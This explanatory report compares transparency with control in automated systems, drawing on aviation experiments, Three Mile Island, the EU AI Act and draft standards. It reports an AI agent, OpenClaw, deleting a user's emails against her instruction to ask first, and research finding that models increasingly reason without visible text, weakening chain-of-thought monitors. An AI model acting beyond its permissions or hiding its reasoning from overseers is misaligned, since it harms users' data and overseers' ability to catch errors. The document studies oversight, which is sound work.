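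### Undo, backup and rollback

Software that acts on data also needs a safe state, and stopping it may not be enough. Suppose an AI agent is moving the ferry's passengers from a cancelled crossing to a later one. If someone stops it after it has deleted the old bookings but before it has made the new ones, the agent is doing no further harm, but the passengers have no seats. Here, a safe state also requires that the records be complete and correct, and there are three common ways to restore them:

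- *Undo* reverses a particular action, for example by moving a deleted message from the bin back to the inbox.
- A *backup* is a separate copy of the data from an earlier time.
- *Rollback* returns a whole system to an earlier state, usually with the help of a backup or a record of changes.

Suppose a company instructs an agent to remove duplicate bookings, and at 2 p.m. the agent wrongly deletes 300 genuine ones. The company made its last backup at 2 a.m., and customers have made 180 new bookings since. Restoring the backup would recover the 300 bookings but lose the 180. Undoing the deletions would recover the 300 and leave the rest alone, but the company can do this only if the system kept a copy of each deleted booking. A log entry that reads "300 bookings deleted" would make the agent's action transparent, but the company couldn't restore the bookings from it.

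Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. An agent with permission to delete both the bookings and their backup can make the data unrecoverable. The same principle applies to the ship's override, which should not depend on the system it controls.

Some actions have no complete way back, because their effects leave the system. A company can often postpone the moment at which this happens.

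| Action | Way back | When it closes | How to keep it open longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Restore it from the bin or a backup | When the bin is empty and no backup exists | Let the agent move files to the bin but not empty it |
| Paying an invoice | Cancel the payment | When the money has left; a refund may then depend on the recipient | Hold all payments until the end of the day |
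| Sending a message | Cancel it before it leaves | When someone has read it; a correction cannot make them forget it | Hold outgoing messages for ten minutes |

Just as a successful takeover has to be completed before the collision, the owner has to notice the mistake, understand it, choose a remedy and carry it out before the action becomes final. Delaying a message by ten minutes doesn't help if she checks the agent's work only once a day.

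Limiting an agent's speed also reduces the damage it can do before someone stops it. If an agent permanently deletes 20 records a second and its owner takes 20 seconds to stop it, she loses 400 records. If the system limits it to one record a second, she loses 20.

Whether an action can be reversed also helps determine where people should approve an agent's work in advance. In Baum and Laux's terms, a gate suits permanent deletions, large payments and messages to outsiders, while a switch is enough for changes that someone can easily undo. This choice has to account for how other people will respond to the action. The company can restore a wrongly cancelled booking in a second, but if the passenger has already received the cancellation notice and taken a bus, he will still miss the ferry.

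## Can a system have one without the other?

A system can be transparent or controllable without being both. US Army researchers built systems of each kind to study how pilots coped, and a nuclear accident and a runaway email agent provide examples from outside the laboratory. The effects of transparency and control are harder to separate, because a person who has no say in what the system does may lose track of events, and a person who misreads the situation can do harm with a working control.

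### Twenty-four aviators, four kinds of automation

For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 qualified army aviators do four jobs at once on a computer. They pressed a button whenever a light came on, kept a drifting circle on a target, retuned a radio when they heard their own call sign, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Software estimated each aviator's workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the software chose a task for the automation to take over, and when the estimate fell too low, the software chose one to give back to the aviator. The automation did each task about as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing every task to it was not always the best choice.

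The researchers varied two things:

- *The display.* The transparent version had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The opaque version had only a row of switches.
- *The handoff.* In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided. In the forced version, the software made the change itself, and the aviator could neither start nor cancel it.

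Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The researchers froze the screen from time to time to ask about the situation, gave questionnaires, and recorded heartbeats and eye movements. They then combined the measures into three groups and tested how much the display and the handoff affected each group. The effect sizes below (η²) range from 0 to 1, and a larger number means the factor accounts for more of the variation.

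| Outcome | Effect of the display | Effect of the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Trust | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload, that the opaque display and voluntary handoffs both improved situation awareness, and that voluntary handoffs increased trust. They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs best overall and the transparent display with forced handoffs worst. They advise asking for the aviator's consent by default, reserving forced handoffs for emergencies, and showing the extra information during training, in quiet periods or on request.

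### Do the averages support the ranking?

The averages that the researchers published support their advice about consent much better than their advice about displays.

| Average result | Opaque, voluntary | Opaque, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Transparent, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as aviators rated it (0–100) | 62 | 61 | 60 | 62 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
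| Communications score (0–100) | 62 | 48 | 77 | 41 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Time spent watching the fuel task while it was automated | 12% | 18% | 14% | 33% |

The aviators multitasked better with the transparent panel than with the opaque one, and their projection, the ability to foresee what comes next, was also higher, although the text reports the opposite for both. They rated their workload nearly the same with either panel.

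The most likely explanation is a sign error. The researchers reversed the multitasking scores so that a higher number would mean a heavier workload, but seem to have interpreted the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. Unless the published averages are wrong, the transparent display with voluntary handoff did at least as well as the design reported as best. It did slightly worse on comprehension but better on multitasking, communications and projection.

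The case for voluntary handoff is stronger. Comprehension and communications scores were higher with it under both displays. With the transparent panel, comprehension fell from 0.82 to 0.57 when aviators lost the choice, so seeing the software's thresholds did not make up for losing it. However, one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the last round, which is easier to answer for someone who turned on the automation herself. Perception was better with forced handoffs.

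The finding on trust depends on where the aviators looked, because their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. They spent more time watching the automated fuel task when the handoff was forced, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as distrust. But the automation was only about 80% reliable, so a supervisor ought to watch it. Watching less is better for oversight only if people still catch the errors, and Vogl and colleagues did not report whether the aviators did.

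The experiment also did not completely separate seeing from controlling. The transparent panel gave aviators some control along with the information, because they could partly adjust how the software made its decisions. With only one panel design, nobody can tell whether the information or the control made the difference.

A ferry company should be careful about applying these results. The aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours, but they did simplified computer tasks without the motion or danger of a real flight. Work passed between person and machine because the person was too busy or not busy enough. Nobody had to recover control after the automation failed, which is the handoff that matters most to the ferry's operator. A rule that the software must ask her before taking over a task could work well on an ordinary crossing but not help when the software fails to detect a kayak.

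### A light that showed the wrong thing

Operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, had a control that could have stopped a leak but did not know they needed to use it. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it stuck open when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped for over two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

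The plant had installed that light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, so it was an attempt at transparency. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position.

A second valve, the block valve, could shut off the same path. Operators closed it about two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve stuck, according to BTW Media, and that stopped the leak. In the meantime they had other clues, including a hot drain pipe, rising radiation inside the containment building and falling pressure in the cooling system. But the control room made these clues hard to put together, and the operators could not tell what the plant was doing. The commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms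 fell more than an hour behind.

The ferry could easily have the same fault. If the screen shows "Holding" as soon as the operator's "hold position" command leaves the control room, she may look away while the ferry carries on towards the kayak. The display should show the command and the measured result separately, for example "Hold command sent" and "Speed 3.0 knots, not falling", so that she can see within a few seconds that her control has failed.

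The operators at Three Mile Island also had a working control and used it the wrong way. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were used to keeping the water in one part of the system at a specified level and feared that it was filling up completely. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency cooling alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. A better light might have prevented this mistake, but the commission also blamed poor training and inadequate emergency procedures.

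A similar incident 18 months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, had no serious consequences. A relief valve stuck open and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, but they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. However, the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which left much less heat to remove, so the comparison does not show how much the two-hour delay mattered.

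### An agent its owner could watch but not stop

Summer Yue's trouble with the AI agent OpenClaw, described earlier, comes close to the reverse case, because she could watch it deleting her emails but could not stop it from her phone. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the agent had earned her trust by working well on a test inbox for weeks. In a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had not stopped until she killed all its processes on the host computer. The agent admitted that it had violated her instruction, an accurate explanation that came too late to save any emails.

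The accounts differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them. All the accounts seem to be based on Yue's own posts.

Yue had some control, since she could stop the agent once she reached the right machine. Her view was also incomplete, because she seems to have learned only afterwards that the agent had lost her instruction to ask first. A list of the agent's current instructions could have warned her before the first deletion. Once the deletions had started, a better display would not have helped, and she needed a way to shut down the process from her phone.

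### Reasoning that no longer appears on the page

An AI system can also become less transparent without any change to its stop button. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers often have a second model read this text, along with the first model's actions, so that they can block harmful steps.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. For example, models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths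 problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that as models get better at predicting text in their basic training, they also get better at reasoning without visible text. Improving that prediction is one of the main ways developers improve models, so this trend is likely to continue.

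People can still shut down a model that doesn't write down its plans, but they may have less time to do so. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a ferry company's bookings and writes that it will delete every booking with a repeated surname. A monitor can read this, notice that it would remove families travelling together, and block the plan. If the agent does the same thing without writing down a plan, the first sign of the mistake is a deleted booking, so some harm is done before anyone knows to stop the agent.

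The maths results show what models can do without visible reasoning, but they don't measure how often models conceal something that matters. A company can also make up for some of the lost transparency with more control. It could require approval for every permanent deletion, or make the agent work on a copy of the bookings until somebody has checked the result. Neither measure depends on knowing the agent's reasoning, although whoever checks the result still has to recognise a mistake.

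### Multiplying the chances

A simple calculation helps to compare the value of a better display with the value of a better control. To prevent harm, the operator has to notice the problem, choose the right response and carry it out in time. The harm she can expect to avert is therefore

harm averted = *H* × P(notice) × P(choose rightly) × P(act in time)

*H* is the harm that would happen if nobody intervened. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

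Two imaginary ferries each have 100 emergencies that would end in a collision unless the operator intervened. Ferry A has a good display but slow controls, while Ferry B has a poor display but fast controls. The company can afford one improvement, which would raise either the operator's chance of noticing an emergency or the chance of acting in time by 15 percentage points.

| | Ferry A | Ferry B |
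|---|---|---|
| Operator notices | 80% | 40% |
| Chooses rightly | 90% | 90% |
| Acts in time | 40% | 80% |
| Collisions prevented now | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| With the better display | 34.2 | 39.6 |
| With the better control | 39.6 | 34.2 |

Both operators prevent the same number of collisions today, but Ferry A should buy the control and Ferry B the display. Even if a perfect display let Ferry A's operator notice every problem and always choose correctly, it would prevent only 40 collisions, barely more than the modest improvement to the controls would.

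The general rule follows from the formula. If a better display adds *d* to the chance of noticing, it averts an extra *H* × *d* × P(choose rightly) × P(act in time). If a better control adds *a* to the chance of acting in time, it averts an extra *H* × *a* × P(notice) × P(choose rightly). The display is worth less than the control when

*d* / P(notice) < *a* / P(act in time)

The improvement that is larger relative to its starting point helps more. To match the better control on Ferry A, a display would have to raise the chance of noticing by 30 percentage points, which is impossible because that chance is already 80%.

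Yue's case and Three Mile Island are near opposite extremes. While Yue was away from the computer, she had almost no chance of acting in time, so a clearer view of the deletions would have been almost useless. As long as the operators at Three Mile Island believed that the relief valve had closed, a block valve that shut twice as fast would not have stopped the leak any sooner.

### Where the multiplication misleads

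The formula is exact as long as the company measures each chance among the cases that got through the earlier steps. If it instead measures noticing in one test and acting in another, then multiplies the two averages, it treats the factors as independent, which they often aren't.

Suppose half of a ferry's emergencies are kayaks that come out from behind a moored boat, and half are swimmers a long way ahead. The kayaks are easy to see but close, while the swimmers are hard to see but leave the operator plenty of time to respond. For simplicity, assume the operator always chooses the right response.

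| Emergency | Notices | Acts in time | Prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak close by | 90% | 20% | 18 |
| Swimmer far ahead | 30% | 90% | 27 |
| Average | 60% | 55% | 22.5 |

Multiplying the averages, 60% by 55%, gives an estimate of 33 collisions prevented in every 100 emergencies, but she actually prevents 22.5. The company would think its ferry much safer than it is. If fog made emergencies harder both to notice and to handle, the company would instead underestimate how many collisions she prevents.

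The averages also do not show where an improvement would help. A display that raised the chance of noticing swimmers to 90% would prevent another 27 collisions per 100 emergencies, counting both kinds together, although the averages predict only 16.5. A display that made the kayaks impossible to miss would prevent only one collision per 100.

Changing one factor can also change another. Suppose the new display on Ferry A raises the operator's chance of noticing from 80% to 95%, but she spends longer reading it, as the ship navigators did in the experiment described earlier. If her chance of acting in time drops from 40% to 33%, she prevents 28.2 collisions instead of 28.8, so the display makes the ferry slightly less safe. An alarm that sounds earlier could improve both chances. If it raised them to 95% and 50%, she would prevent almost 43 collisions. The aviators' comprehension scores suggest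 that control can also affect understanding, since people who could not refuse a handoff kept track of the automation less well.

The formula also leaves out the harm an operator can do. A product of probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the worst result it allows is that the operator makes no difference. At Three Mile Island, the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. To allow for this, the company has to subtract the harm caused by wrong interventions, including those that created a problem where there was none.

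A simulator would give the ferry company a better answer than multiplying separate estimates. The company could simulate complete emergencies in which the software fails, using every combination of the old and new displays and controls, and count the collisions, including any that the operators cause.

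## What do law and technical standards require of each?

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, covers transparency in *Article 13* and human oversight in *Article 14*. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit assessment and policing, and AI safety components in some products. The European Commission publishes the current wording of both articles on its website.

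The Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, who uses it. If one firm writes an automated ferry's navigation software and another runs the ferry, the first is the provider and the second is the deployer. This example illustrates what each clause requires, but the two articles would probably not bind either firm directly, because the Act leaves marine equipment to separate EU legislation.

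### What the deployer must be told

Article 13 requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions. For the ferry, these would cover:

- what the software is for, how accurate it proved in tests, and what could make it less accurate, such as low sun in the cameras;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider can foresee;
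- what the system can show to explain its output, where this applies;
- changes to the software that the provider has planned in advance;
- how to collect, store and interpret the logs;
- the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires.

An operator could learn most of this before her first shift, and it is the kind of disclosure Miller recommended. The article does not specify a live display, but software that showed nothing during a crossing would hardly be transparent enough to use appropriately.

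The last item connects the two articles. The instructions for the ferry company must describe the "hold position" button and how it works, but Article 13 does not require the button itself.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists five things the system must enable the assigned overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

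| Article 14 duty: enable the overseer to | Related duty in Article 13 | What Article 14 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The instructions must describe capabilities and limits | Monitoring during use, and dealing with the anomalies |
| Remain aware of automation bias | None | Attention to the overseer's own habits |
| Interpret the output correctly | Almost the same duty, owed to the deployer | The duty concerns the people doing the job, not just their employer |
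| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | The instructions must describe the measure | Power over particular outputs |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The instructions must describe the measure | Power over the running system |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act both cover interpreting a system's output and understanding its limits, which are matters of transparency. Article 14's monitoring requirement goes further, because an operator cannot detect a fault by reading the manual. Article 14 also requires that operators be able to override or stop the system, which is separate from transparency.

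Awareness of automation bias is neither information about the system nor control over it, and the duty to make operators aware of it is rather weak. A company could remind its operators every morning not to trust the software too much without making them more likely to check it. Experience does not reliably protect against the bias either. The EU's data protection authority cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

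The stopping duty assumes that the system can halt safely, which depends on what else is working and where the system is, as the example of the ferry in a strong wind showed. The article also does not state how quickly an intervention must take effect. A stop button that takes 20 seconds to work could be adequate for a hiring system but useless for a vessel on a canal.

A provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The navigation firm could supply the button and specify that the ferry company must train someone to use it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without that duty, a system could meet Article 14's design requirements but be overseen by someone who isn't allowed to stop the ferry.

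Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In Baum and Laux's terms, this check is a gate, while overriding and stopping are switches. Both count as human oversight under the Act, which uses the term more broadly than Baum and Laux do.

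### When the duties begin

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 13 or 14 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the wording of either article.

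| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private company starts using a hiring system that reached the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

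The omnibus also changed who has to comply by moving machinery to the part of Annex I for products that the EU regulates mainly through their own laws. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs safety-critical functions in machines, so workers can be seriously injured or killed if it fails. The omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures that support such understanding. Article 14 still requires that overseers be able to understand the high-risk system they oversee.

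### How the standards divide the subject

The Act sets goals, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had completed only one standard by then, on quality management. The omnibus gives these delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

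The standards writers took some time to separate transparency from oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight as separate subjects in its request, but an early draft covered all three together. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the Serbian standards institute ISS, still had one part called "Transparency and human oversight". *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that the draft had three separate parts by July. The split may have been purely practical, but providers will now have a separate document to follow for each subject.

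The oversight part is still a draft. The German standards institute published it for comment in August 2026, and the comment period ended on 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft goes into more detail than Article 14 on several points:

- It has a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Article 14 mentions neither.
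- It covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it.
- It treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state as four separate functions.
- It also has a clause on overload and conflict.

A clause on reaction time could make a great difference if it required providers to compare the time an overseer needs with the time available, as in the earlier calculation for the ferry's alarm.

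The draft recognises three categories of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review fits Gaube and colleagues' broad definition of oversight, but it is less clear whether it satisfies Article 14, which requires effective oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". The article also requires oversight to match the risks. If a ferry's system can cause a collision in seconds, a company would find it hard to argue that a weekly review of its logs is enough, even though the review takes place during the years the ferry is in use.

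International standards separate the terms as well.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | Published in 2025 |
| Explainability and interpretability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in 2025 |
| Controllability | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published in 2024 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | In development in July 2026 |
| Transparency of autonomous systems | IEEE 7001 | Published, 2021 edition |

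According to DIN's *Information technology*, ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy of "information elements" so that organisations can work out who needs to know what about an AI system. It is also a European standard. IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. Both standards treat transparency as giving people information. ISO's vocabulary defines controllability as the property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how a system functions, which is close to what robot designers call directability.

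*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the European framework and ISO/IEC 42105 are meant to guide compliance testing. These documents will not settle how to test the person overseeing a system. Only an experiment can show whether operators will notice when they need to press a stop button.

### The data protection supervisor's doubts

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined common assumptions about oversight. The paper does not interpret the law. It argues that many people who write rules or buy systems expect too much of the human in charge.

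One of these assumptions is that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. EDPS accepts that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works, but warns that they may not reveal when the system meets a case it cannot handle. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed system look sound. The paper cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

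The same paper recommends that systems explain their decisions, and cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. That research supports using simple explanations, yet simple explanations seem to have misled the clinicians. The two findings are consistent if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check, as they may have done for Wright and colleagues' participants. The ferry's operator can check "slowing for a kayak on the right" by looking at that part of the picture, but "route assessed as safe" gives her nothing to check.

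EDPS also disputes the assumption that operators have adequate means to override a system. Controls may be slow or confusing, and many systems prioritize automatic operation over manual input. Its example is an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisors could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess.

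The Polish advisors had the formal power to override an output, as Article 14 describes. Even if a provider had built the override exactly as the law requires, the advisors would still have lacked the time and, in some offices, the permission to use it, because of failures in the deployer's organisation.

In another example, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could not have raised a grade even if they had understood the algorithm perfectly.

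### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

Some critics think a legal duty of oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can legitimise flawed systems, because people often cannot do the checking that the rules assume. An agency can then answer complaints about its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

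The EDPS similarly warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies a defective algorithm, since organisations may then put less effort into testing and postpone improvements. Operators may not notice subtle errors, and some harm occurs before they can act. If police stop someone because of a false match, that person has already been harmed, even if an officer releases him ten minutes later.

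The paper describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre that supports the criticism. In the study, 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An employer probably could not rely on such people to correct a biased system.

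An operator may be wrongly blamed for failing at a job that few people could do well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time, but also that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure she was watching the road. Blaming only her would have left that problem in place for the next driver. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that investigators look at the alarms, procedures and workload before they ask why the person failed to act.

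### Replies to the critics

Article 14 of the Act describes oversight as a protection against risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", including those on accuracy and robustness. The law therefore doesn't let oversight replace a sound system. For example, a provider cannot lawfully sell ferry software that often fails to detect kayaks on the grounds that someone will be watching. In practice, however, companies and regulators may still become less careful once a person is in place.

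Others reply that organisations should have to show that oversight works before they use a system. Green proposed this for government agencies. EDPS describes a scheme by Johann Laux that rests on "institutionalised distrust", meaning that the rules should assume overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using the system in a detailed report, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people share decisions, and accept challenges in court. They would also publish the results of testing their human oversight and disclose whether it is genuine or merely symbolic. Transparency here serves a different purpose, which is to let the public check the overseers.

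Proving that oversight is effective is difficult but possible. Suppose the ferry company runs 60 simulated crossings in which the software fails to detect something, and the operator catches every failure. Someone who misses one failure in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the company has good evidence that she misses fewer than that. For equally good evidence that she misses fewer than one in 100, she would have to catch about 300 simulated failures without a miss. These figures assume that the simulated failures resemble real ones. The company would also have to include crossings without faults to count how often she intervenes needlessly.

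Operators in a test know that something is about to go wrong, so they are more alert than usual. Airport security has a partial solution, which EDPS recommends as a model. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. A ferry company could similarly add fictional kayaks to an operator's screen, provided that the operator's response could not endanger a real ferry.

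Records from daily use are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean the officers rarely thought for themselves, or that the system was usually right. To tell which, auditors need to know what happened when the system was wrong, or ask officers to record their own assessment before they see the system's.

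Even good evidence from before deployment goes out of date as operators grow complacent and providers update the software. The ferry company would therefore have to repeat its tests, at least after every major update, and decide in advance what it will do if the operator fails one.
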